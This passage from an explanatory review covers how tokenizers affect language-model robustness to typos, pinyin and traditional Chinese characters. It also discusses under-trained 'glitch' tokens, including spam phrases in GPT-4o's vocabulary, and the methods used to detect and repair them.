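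| Tokenizer | Accuracy, original questions | Average drop | Drop from noise, English | Drop from noise, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| ByT5 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| BLOOM | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
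| Gemma 2 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Small differences in the average drop mean little. When Altıntaş and colleagues retrained the Llama 3.2 version from two other random starting points, its drop was 0.24 and 0.27 instead of 0.26. The drops for GPT-4o and Qwen 3 are both within that range. Only TokenMonster clearly differs from the others, which all fall between 0.22 and 0.27.

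### Typing errors

"Noise" in the table means accidental damage, such as typing errors, missing letters and mistakes by software that reads scanned pages. In English, a typing error often breaks a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces. GPT-4o's tokenizer has one token for "doctor" but cuts "doctro" into "doct" and "ro".

Chinese typists often make errors by picking the wrong character from the pinyin menu, which can turn 车站 ("station") into 车展 ("car show"). Every character is still valid and may have its own token, so the error changes the meaning without producing unusual token fragments.

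Noise caused an average drop of 0.21 outside English and 0.15 in English, but the tests differ between languages. Keyboard errors alone caused a drop of 0.19 in Chinese and 0.18 in English. Scanning errors did more damage in Chinese (0.24) than in English (0.16). The largest difference was for missing spaces, with a drop of 0.53 in Chinese and 0.17 in English. Chinese has no spaces to remove, so the Chinese test used pinyin without spaces, which is a much bigger change than running English words together. Comparable typing errors therefore don't clearly do more damage in Chinese than in English.

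*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated typing errors based on the keyboard layouts of different languages and tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. The errors lowered performance, particularly when models had to write text or reason. Larger models were not reliably more robust, and adding examples to the prompt didn't help. The families differ in training data as well as tokenizers, so these results don't isolate the effect of the tokenizers.

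### The Chinese results

The next table shows the relative drop for several changes to the Chinese questions. It also gives the number of tokens per Chinese word in ordinary translated sentences.

| Tokenizer | Tokens per word | Traditional characters | Pinyin, no tones | Pinyin, with tones | Zero-width characters | Keyboard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 5.00 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.46 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
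| TokenMonster | 4.92 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | 3.54 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.49 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 1.44 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.57 | −0.03 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 | 1.28 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.21 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| BLOOM | 1.16 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.37 | −0.07 | 0.11 |
| Average of all 14 | 2.33 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.19 |

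These numbers represent very few questions. On average, the models answered about 30 of the 40 original Chinese questions correctly. (The language headings in the published table of these scores appear to be mixed up, and 30 is the figure that fits the other tables.) The average drop of 0.11 for traditional characters is about three questions, Qwen 3's drop of 0.18 is five, and GPT-4o's drop of 0.03 is one.

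That makes it risky to explain the differences between tokenizers. For example, TokenMonster splits nearly every character into bytes and ByT5 splits all of them, but with traditional characters TokenMonster's drop is only 0.02, while ByT5's is 0.18, among the largest. Having no special tokens for simplified words to lose therefore doesn't fully explain why TokenMonster copes well.

Switching to traditional characters did little damage with most tokenizers, even though the paper describes the Chinese training text as simplified. Many characters are the same in both scripts, and some traditional text probably got into the training data. The switch also matters less for about a third of the questions because their answers are numbers, which look the same in either script.

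Zero-width characters did no harm on average. The individual results range from four more correct answers to four fewer, as one would expect from chance. The tokenizers of XGLM and mBERT (the multilingual version of BERT) remove or replace these characters before splitting the text. Most of the others have a token for them, which seems not to have affected the models' answers. In Farsi, however, the average drop was 0.24. Farsi writers use zero-width characters to control how letters join, so a misplaced one can change how a word looks.

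Altıntaş and colleagues tested look-alike characters in English only. Swaps such as replacing a Latin "o" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter caused an average drop of 0.11. The wide Latin letters that Chinese and Japanese input programs can produce caused a drop of 0.57. The drop was only 0.07 with XGLM's tokenizer, which first converts wide letters into ordinary ones.

### Pinyin

Pinyin without tones was by far the hardest change for Chinese. Guessing among four answers would get ten of the 40 questions right. The models with the GPT-4o and Qwen 3 tokenizers got ten, and the average was about twelve. Most of the models were close to guessing, so the differences in the pinyin column are weak evidence about the tokenizers. Tone marks helped, but the average drop was still 0.49.

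The models probably did worse on pinyin because they had seen too little of it to learn what it means. Unfamiliar tokens can't be the main reason, since ByT5 encodes the letters of *xue xi* with the same tokens it uses for those letters in English words, and its model still lost almost half of its correct answers.

Pinyin also leaves out information. Even with tone marks, 全力 ("with full effort"), 权利 ("rights") and 权力 ("power") are all written *quán lì*. Models might therefore handle pinyin poorly even after plenty of training on it. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* tested this by training small models of 134 million parameters from scratch, some on Chinese characters and some on the same text in pinyin with tone marks.

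In one test, models had to choose which of two words fitted a sentence, using 1,000 pairs of words that sound the same apart from their tones. In 229 pairs, both words have the same pinyin even with tone marks, so models trained on pinyin could not distinguish them. On the other pairs, models trained on characters were correct 96 percent of the time and those trained on pinyin 89 percent. The pinyin models also did 5 to 7 points worse on words that don't sound alike, so similar sounds explain only a small part of the gap.

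A model trained on pinyin can therefore read it reasonably well, so most of the loss in TokSuite must come from too little training on pinyin. Pinyin also doesn't reliably reduce the number of tokens. In the main experiment, it took about 10 percent more tokens than characters did, but with a vocabulary of 64,000 entries it took 2 percent fewer when BPE started from whole syllables and whole characters instead of bytes.

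People in India often type their languages in Latin letters, much as Chinese can be written in pinyin. *Script Gap* (2025) tested how well models sorted medical messages in Indian languages by urgency, and found that they did worse when the messages were in Latin letters. When GPT-4o first converted these messages into the language's usual script, most of the loss disappeared, and scores came within 1 to 1.5 points of those for messages written in that script. GPT-4o evidently could work out what the Latin letters stood for, but it sorted the messages better when the conversion was a separate step. A program that receives pinyin could likewise convert it to characters first, although none of these studies tested this on Chinese.

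### How an English tokenizer came out ahead

TokenMonster's lead is surprising because its vocabulary is small and contains almost no Chinese. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it leads because it tokenizes text consistently. Gemma 2 has separate tokens for "hello" depending on whether it has a capital letter or a space in front. TokenMonster treats these variants as the same word, so the model receives nearly the same tokens for each. It also looks ahead before deciding where to cut, which limits the number of ways it can split a word.

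Some of the English results support this explanation. Changing the capital letters in the questions caused an average drop of 0.14, while TokenMonster's model improved slightly (−0.03). But Chinese has neither capital letters nor spaces between words, so this kind of consistency can't help much in Chinese. TokenMonster uses 4.92 tokens per Chinese word, almost as many as ByT5, which means it passes nearly all Chinese text to the model as single bytes.

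This robustness comes with lower accuracy on the original questions. The model answered 76 percent of them correctly, compared with 84 percent on average and 88 percent for the model with Qwen 3's tokenizer. TokenMonster also produces about four times as many tokens as Qwen 3's tokenizer for the same Chinese text.

The lower starting point matters because the score is relative. Multiplying each model's original accuracy by the share that it kept gives a rough idea of how well it did on the rewritten questions:

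| Model | Original accuracy | Average drop | Approximate accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| ByT5 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2, read byte by byte | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

TokenMonster's model lost the least accuracy when the questions were rewritten, but it answered the rewritten questions no better than the other models did, so a user who wants correct answers has no reason to prefer it.

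The last row shows that a relative score can be misleading. It comes from a method that converts a model's predictions for tokens into predictions for single bytes. The method reduced the average drop of the Gemma 2 version from 0.26 to 0.17, the same as TokenMonster's. But it lowered accuracy on the original questions so much that accuracy on the altered questions fell too, despite the smaller relative drop.

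A model that starts with lower accuracy can also lose less of it, because guessing alone gives 25 percent. Of the correct answers above that level, TokenMonster's model lost about a quarter and Qwen 3's lost over a third, so the lower starting point explains only part of TokenMonster's advantage.

### Larger models and more training

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than the size of the model or the length of its training. To test size, they trained three models with Llama 3.2's tokenizer:

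| Parameters | Original accuracy | Average drop | Drop from noise, English | Drop from noise, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 billion | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 7 billion | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The average hardly changed, but noise reduced the largest model's performance only about half as much as the smallest model's. The largest was the only model in the experiment with 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the tokenizers would rank the same way at that size.

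The amount of training text is less of a concern. The models were trained on the same number of tokens, which came to 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's tokenizer and 477 with XGLM's. When four of the models were trained on identical text instead, the drops were between 0.23 and 0.25, close to the earlier results.

The tests of existing models are harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Altıntaş and colleagues ran the same questions on models that companies had trained on far more data:

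| Model | Original accuracy | Average drop | Average drop of the TokSuite model with this tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| XGLM-564M | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Qwen3-8B's drop was less than half that of Altıntaş and colleagues' own model with the same tokenizer. The difference of 0.15 is larger than the 0.10 range between the best and worst tokenizers in TokSuite, although they call the improvement modest. The companies' models probably learned many of the unusual spellings by training on more and messier text. XGLM has the smallest drop, but only because it answered half of the original questions wrong.

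Decorative letters, such as circled or upside-down ones, still caused an average drop of 0.46 in the companies' models, compared with 0.53 in TokSuite. The largest model tested had 35 billion parameters, so today's strongest models may well do better.

### Are traditional characters at a disadvantage?

If models gave worse answers in traditional characters, that would be unfair to the people who normally write in them. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a set of tests about Taiwan, points out that most evaluations of models used there are translated from English or written in simplified Chinese. Such tests would not reveal this disadvantage.

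In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and two made for Taiwan, in both simplified and traditional characters. They described 110 things that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan and asked the models to name them. A pineapple, for instance, is 菠萝 (*bōluó*) on the mainland and 鳳梨 (*fènglí*) in Taiwan. All the models except Breeze, one of the two made for Taiwan, were right more often when the question was in simplified characters.

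The most common problem was that the models used a word from the wrong region. They repeatedly gave the mainland word for an average of 37.5 of the 110 things when asked in traditional characters, but repeatedly gave the Taiwanese word for only 4.4 when asked in simplified characters.

The tokenizer is unlikely to be the reason models choose mainland words. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 failed to recognize the item about equally often in both scripts, so they understood the traditional text and then chose the mainland word. Lyu and colleagues also searched nine large text collections and found that mainland words were particularly common for the items that models got wrong, which suggests that the training data is the cause.

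Lyu and colleagues had more reason to suspect the tokenizer in a test on hiring. They gave the models ten mainland names in simplified characters and ten Taiwanese names in traditional ones, and asked which employee seemed best qualified. Most models preferred the Taiwanese names. Most of the tokenizers split a name into more tokens in traditional characters than in simplified ones, and the researchers think this probably contributed to the bias.

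Their follow-up casts doubt on a simple link. It used names that differ only in script, and most models preferred the simplified versions. The higher token count of traditional names can't by itself explain why models favoured them in one test and avoided them in the other. The follow-up had only six names, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the tokenizer, the training data and preferences for particular characters.

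In *Research on Graph-Retrieval Augmented Generation Based on Historical Text Knowledge Graphs* (2025), models based on Qwen2-7B generally extracted information better from historical texts in simplified characters than from those in traditional characters. The paper suggests the larger amount of simplified training text and differences in tokenization as possible reasons, but doesn't test either explanation.

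Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RegioZH*, provide better evidence that script is not the main problem. Local writers prepared 2,607 questions about expressions from five regions, and 11 models answered them:

| Region | Usual script | Average accuracy of the models | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | traditional | 60.9% | 83.4% |
| Mainland China | simplified | 58.1% | 85.6% |
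| Malaysia | simplified | 54.2% | 78.1% |
| Hong Kong | traditional | 39.4% | 81.5% |
| Singapore | simplified | 31.5% | 79.5% |

The models did best on questions from Taiwan, where people write traditional characters, and worst on those from Singapore, where they write simplified ones. SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asia, answered 74 percent of the Taiwanese questions correctly but only 8.5 percent of those from Hong Kong, even though the tokenizer and the script were the same.

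The Hong Kong questions are mostly in Cantonese, which has many words and some grammar of its own. Zheng and colleagues measured the distance between a model's internal representations of these sentences and those of sentences from the other regions. Converting the Hong Kong sentences to simplified characters reduced the distance from 1.22 to 0.75, and also rewriting them in formal standard Chinese reduced it to 0.11. The script therefore accounts for some of the distance, but the Cantonese wording accounts for more.

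Converting the questions from one script to the other changed accuracy only marginally. Conversion changes the characters but not the choice of words, so Taiwan's 鳳梨 becomes 凤梨, for example, rather than the mainland's 菠萝.

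## Spam phrases and other tokens a model hardly knows

A model can also mishandle normally spelled text if the text contains a token that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. Researchers call these under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens when they cause strange behaviour. They exist because developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and later train the model on another. Suppose spammers have copied the slogan 天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every day") onto thousands of web pages. If those pages are in the tokenizer's training data, the slogan can become a single token. If the developers then remove spam from the model's training data, that token rarely appears there.

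If a spam slogan has its own token but rarely appears in the training text, the token's embedding stays close to its random starting values, because the model learns what an input token means only from text that contains it. The model can't use the slogan's characters either, since it receives only the token's number. A model whose vocabulary lacks the slogan can handle it better, because it receives several shorter tokens that it has learned from other sentences.

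The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username in GPT-2's vocabulary. MIT Technology Review reported in *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024) that it made ChatGPT give bizarre, unrelated answers. Sander Land, an engineer at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the magazine that a model given such a token "gets kind of a random signal".

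Land and his colleague Max Bartolo give the best evidence for this explanation in *Fishing for Magikarp*, which includes several models that share a vocabulary but learned from different text. They tested just under 1,000 suspicious tokens in each model:

| Vocabulary | Model | Model's training text | Under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | close to the tokenizer's | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | different | 103 |
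| GPT-2 | GPT-J | different | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | same collection | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | different | 178 |

Reusing a vocabulary with new training text is therefore associated with many more under-trained tokens. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

A string can become a token even if it appears in only one document, because BPE counts total occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from. The data used to train the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a programming model, is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its odd tokens. One file with solutions to a word game produced several tokens for Swiss German dialects.

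Other under-trained tokens are fragments left over from building longer tokens. A Japanese model from Rakuten has a token for 稲田大学, the last four characters of 早稲田大学 ("Waseda University"). The tokenizer nearly always merges this fragment into the token for the full name, so the fragment rarely appears as a separate token in training.

### How to find under-trained tokens

Having a model repeat every token in its vocabulary would take a long time, so Land and Bartolo first look for suspicious embeddings. Most models have two embeddings for each token, an input embedding for reading it and an output embedding for predicting it. Many developers use weight decay, which pulls all numbers in the model slightly towards zero at each training step. If a token never occurs in the training data, its input embedding only shrinks, so a vector with a very small length suggests that the model hardly knows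 the token.

Some models use the same embeddings for reading and predicting, and these need another test. At each step, training lowers the probability of every token that doesn't come next. Tokens that never come next are all pushed in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of tokens that are certainly unused, such as placeholders, and call the result u. For each token i with output embedding Eᵢ, they calculate the cosine distance

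distance(i) = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖).

With only two numbers per embedding, u might be (3, 4). A token at (6, 8) points in the same direction as u, so its distance is 0 and it is probably under-trained. A token at (4, −3) is at a right angle to u and has a distance of 1.

They then take the most suspicious 2 percent of the vocabulary and ask the model to repeat each token, using prompts that make repetition almost certain for an ordinary token. They count a token as under-trained if the probability of repeating it stays below 1 percent in every prompt. To check how many such tokens this method misses, they ran the prompts on 49,575 tokens of OLMo and found 191 under-trained ones. Testing only the top 2 percent found 175, so it missed about one in twelve.

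In most models, between 0.1 and 1 percent of the vocabulary was under-trained. The share was higher in Qwen 1.5, whose 32-billion-parameter version failed on 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens tested. Those failures make up 1.6 percent of its vocabulary, but the test was limited to 2 percent of the vocabulary, and with such a high failure rate there were probably more under-trained tokens in the rest. Some of the tokens that failed came from GPT-4's vocabulary, on which Qwen's is based. Alibaba added others, including archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that don't occur in normal text.

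The number of tokens a model fails on depends on the model as well as the vocabulary. The 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma have the same vocabulary, but the smaller one failed on 3,161 tokens and the larger one on 800.

The method leaves out tokens that contain only part of a character, because a prompt can't include them as ordinary text. It therefore doesn't measure how well a model has learned the fragments of rare Chinese characters. It also needs the model's embeddings, which most companies keep secret. Land and Bartolo could test closed models only by prompting them to repeat a string. This exposed tokens in GPT-4o such as 天天中彩票APP, the lottery slogan with "app" at the end.

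### The discovery of spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, with a new vocabulary meant to handle languages other than English better. The next day, Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, listed the 100 longest Chinese tokens in that vocabulary. MIT Technology Review reported that only three were common enough for everyday conversation and that the rest came from gambling and pornography. A follow-up article counted more than 90 spam tokens and named two political exceptions, "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and "People's Republic of China".

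Spammers often insert such phrases into unrelated websites so that search engines will list them. Google had indexed a page on a US National Institutes of Health website that contained the Chinese name of a pornography site. The same name appeared in at least five of GPT-4o's tokens.

Cai concluded that OpenAI had not properly cleaned the Chinese part of the tokenizer's data. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions. GPT-4's longest Chinese tokens were harmless by comparison, such as the words for "life cycle" and "automatically generated". Both are common in programming, which fits the earlier estimate that most of the data for GPT-4's tokenizer was code.

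Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) misread the list of 100 tokens as meaning that spam made up 90 percent of the language used to train the model. Readers objected in the comments that the tokenizer and the model learn from different data. One added that spammers often repeat long phrases. Ordinary writers vary their sentences, so few of their long strings recur often enough to become tokens, even if their writing makes up most of the text.

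It is less clear whether other languages have the same problem. One user reported similar Korean tokens, but a commenter on Language Log found that the longest Korean ones were mostly verbs with formal endings and English loanwords. Deedy Das, an investor who speaks Hindi and Bengali, found no spam among the longest tokens in either language, and suspects that Hindi and Bengali websites are mostly news. The Japanese tokens include 風吹けば名無し, a default name for anonymous users of a baseball forum.

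### Counting the polluted tokens

Zhang and colleagues, the researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere who counted the Chinese tokens in several vocabularies, also made the most thorough study of spam in them. They call a Chinese token polluted if its content is undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese. They divide such tokens into five categories. The counts are for GPT-4o's tokens of three or more Chinese characters:

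| Category | Example | Tokens | Share of long tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 天天中彩票, "win the lottery every day" | 459 | 27.7% |
| Adult content | 青青草, "green grass", the name of a pornography app | 219 | 13.2% |
| Online video | 在线观看, "watch online" | 47 | 2.8% |
| Anomalous | 给主人留下些什么吧, "leave something for the owner" | 34 | 2.1% |
| Online games | 传奇私服, an unlicensed server for the game Legend | 14 | 0.8% |
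| All | | 773 | 46.6% |

Six experts with doctorates and six students, all native speakers, labelled the tokens. They could search Google for tokens whose meaning wasn't obvious, such as "green grass". If at least three of the first five results were pornography or gambling, they chose that category. If the meaning remained unclear, they chose "anomalous". The labels therefore depend partly on what Google returned in 2025.

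Zhang and colleagues give two very different figures for the extent of the pollution. Their summary puts pornography and gambling at more than 23 percent of the long tokens, but by their own table the two make up 41 percent. The lower figure fits another count in the appendix, which covers all five categories and includes tokens of two characters. Subtracting one count from the other gives the share for each length:

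| Length of token | Tokens | Polluted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two characters | about 2,260 | 139 | 6% |
| Three or more | about 1,660 | 773 | 47% |
| Two or more | 3,920 | 912 | 23% |

Pollution is thus much more common among long tokens, and most extreme in Cai's list of the very longest. The totals are less certain than the numbers of polluted tokens. A picture of the labelling program in the preprint by Zhang and colleagues shows a total of only 923 tokens of three or more characters. If that is right, 84 percent of the long tokens were polluted.

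Even so, the 912 polluted tokens make up less than half a percent of GPT-4o's vocabulary. Replacing them with ordinary Chinese words could only slightly reduce the number of tokens in normal text.

### Nine vocabularies compared

Other vocabularies have far more Chinese tokens, too many to label by hand, so Zhang and colleagues trained a version of GLM-4 on the labelled GPT-4o tokens. For each new token, the model received the first ten Google results and chose a category. The experts labelled the GPT-4o examples in the table, and the other examples come from the model's lists of polluted tokens.

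| Vocabulary | Long tokens labelled as polluted | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 773 | 46.6% | 天天中彩票 |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.7% | 106 are "anomalous" |
| Qwen 2 to 3 | 48 | 1.0% | 大发快三 (a lottery game), 网络游戏 ("online game") |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% | 锅内倒入植物油烧热 ("heat vegetable oil in the pan") |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 17 | 0.17% | 性疾病 ("sexual disease"), 地区和 ("region and") |
| MiniCPM | 6 | 5.8% | 在线观看 ("watch online") |
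| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.8% | 菲律宾申博 (a gambling site) |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% | 的游戏 ("game", with a particle) |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0% | – |

Many of the labels are doubtful. "Sexual disease" is an ordinary medical term, and "heat vegetable oil in the pan" comes from recipes. The only Gemma token labeled polluted means "game". The program also flagged iQiyi, a large legal video service, and the popular game League of Legends. Qwen's list does contain real spam, including the names of lottery games and unlicensed game servers. Still, the true numbers for most of these vocabularies are probably lower than the table shows, so correcting the errors would make GPT-4o's vocabulary stand out even more.

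The high percentages for Llama 3 and MiniCPM mean little because each has only about 100 long tokens, so 5.8 percent is just six tokens. MiniCPM's numbers are identical to Llama 3's in all five categories, which may be a copying error.

### Explaining and repeating the phrases

Zhang and colleagues tested ten OpenAI models by asking them to explain or repeat normal and polluted tokens. They used DeepSeek V3, whose vocabulary doesn't contain GPT-4o's polluted tokens, to grade the explanations. A repetition was correct only if it matched the token exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

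| Model | Explain, normal | Explain, polluted | Repeat, normal | Repeat, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo repeated all the same phrases correctly. It uses the older vocabulary, which lacks the polluted tokens, so it received the phrases in smaller pieces. The wording and length of the phrases, the instructions and the scoring therefore can't explain GPT-4o's failures.

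The wording does explain part of the gap in the other task. GPT-4 Turbo also did 14 points worse on the polluted phrases, probably because slogans and website names are hard to explain. GPT-4o did 44 points worse, a drop about 30 points larger than GPT-4 Turbo's. The two models differ in their training, so the vocabulary may not account for all of those 30 points.

A stronger test keeps the model and the text the same and changes only the tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this with ten open models in *GlitchPatch*. They looked for tokens that a model couldn't repeat, spell or measure in characters, and replaced each with shorter tokens that spell the same text. Splitting a token into the two pieces that BPE had merged to make it fixed 38 to 44 percent of these tokens in the three models tested. Choosing the best of several splits for each token fixed 85 percent on average across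 all ten models, and 82 percent of the tokens that the models had been unable to repeat. The failures must therefore come largely from the tokens themselves.

Tang and colleagues found problems with 12 to 20 percent of each vocabulary, far more than the 0.1 to 1 percent that Land and Bartolo found. Tang and colleagues used a much broader definition, counting a token if the model fails any one of the three tasks. Models often have trouble spelling or counting the characters of tokens they otherwise know well, so most of these tokens are probably not under-trained in the narrower sense.

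### Estimating the amount of spam from a token's number

BPE adds common strings first, so a token's number gives a rough idea of how often the string occurred in the tokenizer-training data. Zhang and colleagues used token numbers to estimate how common single phrases were. They trained tokenizers on four public collections of text, counted each token and fitted curves of the form

F(i) = eᵃ × iᵇ,

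where F(i) is the frequency of token number i, and a and b come from the data. If b were −1, for example, token 100,000 would occur half as often as token 50,000. Real tokens scatter widely around such a curve, so the researchers fitted a lower limit, a median and an upper limit.

For most collections, the limits contained at least 96 percent of the true frequencies. For Dolma, limits from the other three collections contained only 60 to 69 percent. The researchers also estimated that 3.1 percent of the Chinese text in mC4, a collection of web pages, was polluted, while a check of the actual text found 2.1 percent. The method was less reliable for single categories.

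They then applied it to GPT-4o's token number 185,946, the name of a Japanese adult-film actress. Using the median curve, they estimated that the name makes up 0.000085 percent of the Chinese text. The name is only a small fraction of the text on web pages that mention her, so they divided by that fraction to estimate that those pages make up 0.5 percent of the Chinese text.

It isn't clear what the 0.5 percent is a share of. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a share of GPT-4o's Chinese training data, and their formula divides by Chinese text. But to check the figure, they added pages about the actress to the Pile, a mainly English collection, so that the pages made up 0.5 percent of the whole. The name then became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

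Chinese made up at most about 1.4 percent of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer, according to the earlier estimate from the merges. If the pages were 0.5 percent of the Chinese text, they were at most 0.007 percent of all the text. If they were 0.5 percent of all the text, they were more than a third of the Chinese text, which seems too much for pages that mention one actress. Either way, the figure can only apply to the tokenizer's training text, because the model's own training text doesn't affect the vocabulary.

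Zhang and colleagues also report that the name appeared 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello". Most of this factor comes from length, because their formula weights each token by its number of bytes. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, which alone gives a factor of 2.5. The two token numbers differ by only 1.4 percent, so by this method the two strings appeared about equally often in the tokenizer's training data. It is still surprising that the name was as common as a greeting, but less so than the reported factor of 2.6.

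### What the gpt-oss weights revealed

When OpenAI published the gpt-oss models in August 2025, outsiders could for the first time examine embeddings for GPT-4o's vocabulary. Many spam phrases, including 天天好彩票 ("good lottery every day") and 北京赛车怎么 ("how to" followed by the name of a gambling game), had some of the longest input embeddings of all tokens outside basic Latin script. If these phrases had not appeared in the training data, their embeddings should have been among the shortest. About 936 embeddings were very short, but nearly all belonged to reserved tokens and to bytes that ordinary text rarely or never contains.

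A short embedding is therefore not a reliable sign of a problem token in this vocabulary. Many of these phrases seem to have appeared in the model's training data. The reason their embeddings are so long is unknown. Length depends on several features of the training, so it can't be used to determine how often a phrase appeared.

Another test used about 50 Chinese tokens with long embeddings. GPT-5, which has the same vocabulary, tried four times to translate each one into English and name its language. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, it got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, which has a different vocabulary, answered correctly throughout, so the phrases can be translated.

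The tokens that GPT-5 interpreted correctly must have appeared in its training data. The models did better on tokens that appear more often on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with a correlation of 0.45. GitHub may be one source of the phrases, since it hosts both spam pages and lists of forbidden words for content filters. But common phrases are likely to appear on GitHub even if the models learned them elsewhere.

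These results don't fit the explanation that developers filtered the spam out before training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model meets the phrases in its first and largest stage of training but not in the later stages, when it learns to follow instructions. One news page in mC4 has ordinary text in the middle and spam at both ends, with one lottery phrase appearing 67 times. A model may learn from such pages only that one spam phrase tends to follow another. That would explain why models often respond to a polluted token with other spam, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

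Unusual tokens also leave traces in the output table of gpt-oss, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) analysed this table without running the model and identified 植物百科通 (roughly "plant encyclopedia guide"), a token that Chinese and Japanese users already knew to cause errors. In a small Qwen 2.5 model, Miyashita found groups of tokens too offensive to print, which remained after the model was trained to follow instructions.

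### Whether OpenAI's newer models keep the vocabulary

GPT-5 kept GPT-4o's vocabulary, including the polluted tokens, but it is unclear whether the models of 2026 did too. The example code for OpenAI's tokenizer library still used this vocabulary in August 2026, but the only model it named was GPT-4o (Jain, 2026, *tiktoken 0.14.0*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as "a new base" and "a new pre-train", according to the LifeArchitect.ai page *GPT 6*. Training from scratch is the natural time to change a model's vocabulary, but the new model can still reuse the old one.

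Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Their evidence for GPT-6 is a user's report that ChatGPT repeated a token endlessly. A model can get stuck in a loop for other reasons, so the report doesn't show that GPT-6 has the old vocabulary or its spam phrases.

### Preventing and repairing the damage

The best time to deal with polluted tokens is before training the model. Land told MIT Technology Review that developers should apply the same filters to the tokenizer's data as to the model's. This is hard because they usually build the tokenizer early and keep improving the filters for months. Das, who had worked on Google's search engine, said that even simple measures, such as automatically translating pages that contain certain keywords, would catch much of the spam.

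Land and Bartolo add that developers should look for under-trained tokens after a small test run, while they can still change the vocabulary. They also suggest limiting how much one document can add to a pair's count, so that a single file can't create a token. This limit would help less against spam, which appears on many pages.

Once a model is in use, removing a bad token from the tokenizer can break good ones. Tang and colleagues give an example from Qwen3.8, whose tokenizer has to form the problem token "rastructure" before it can form "Infrastructure". Deleting the merge that creates "rastructure" therefore prevents both tokens, and the model then failed their tests on "Infrastructure". Deleting the last merge of every problem token fixed 41 percent of them but damaged 6 percent of the normal tokens, so the total number of problem tokens rose.

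Their own method leaves the tokenizer unchanged and replaces problem tokens in its output. If "rastructure" appears as a token by itself, the method replaces it with shorter tokens, while "Infrastructure" stays whole. This raised five models' average accuracy from 45 to 68 percent on tasks involving problem tokens, such as copying text exactly and completing names in code. The method can't help when no other tokens spell the same text, as with 5 percent of Qwen3.8's problem tokens. The list of replacements must also be rebuilt for each new version of a model, which took up to about two hours on eight GPUs.

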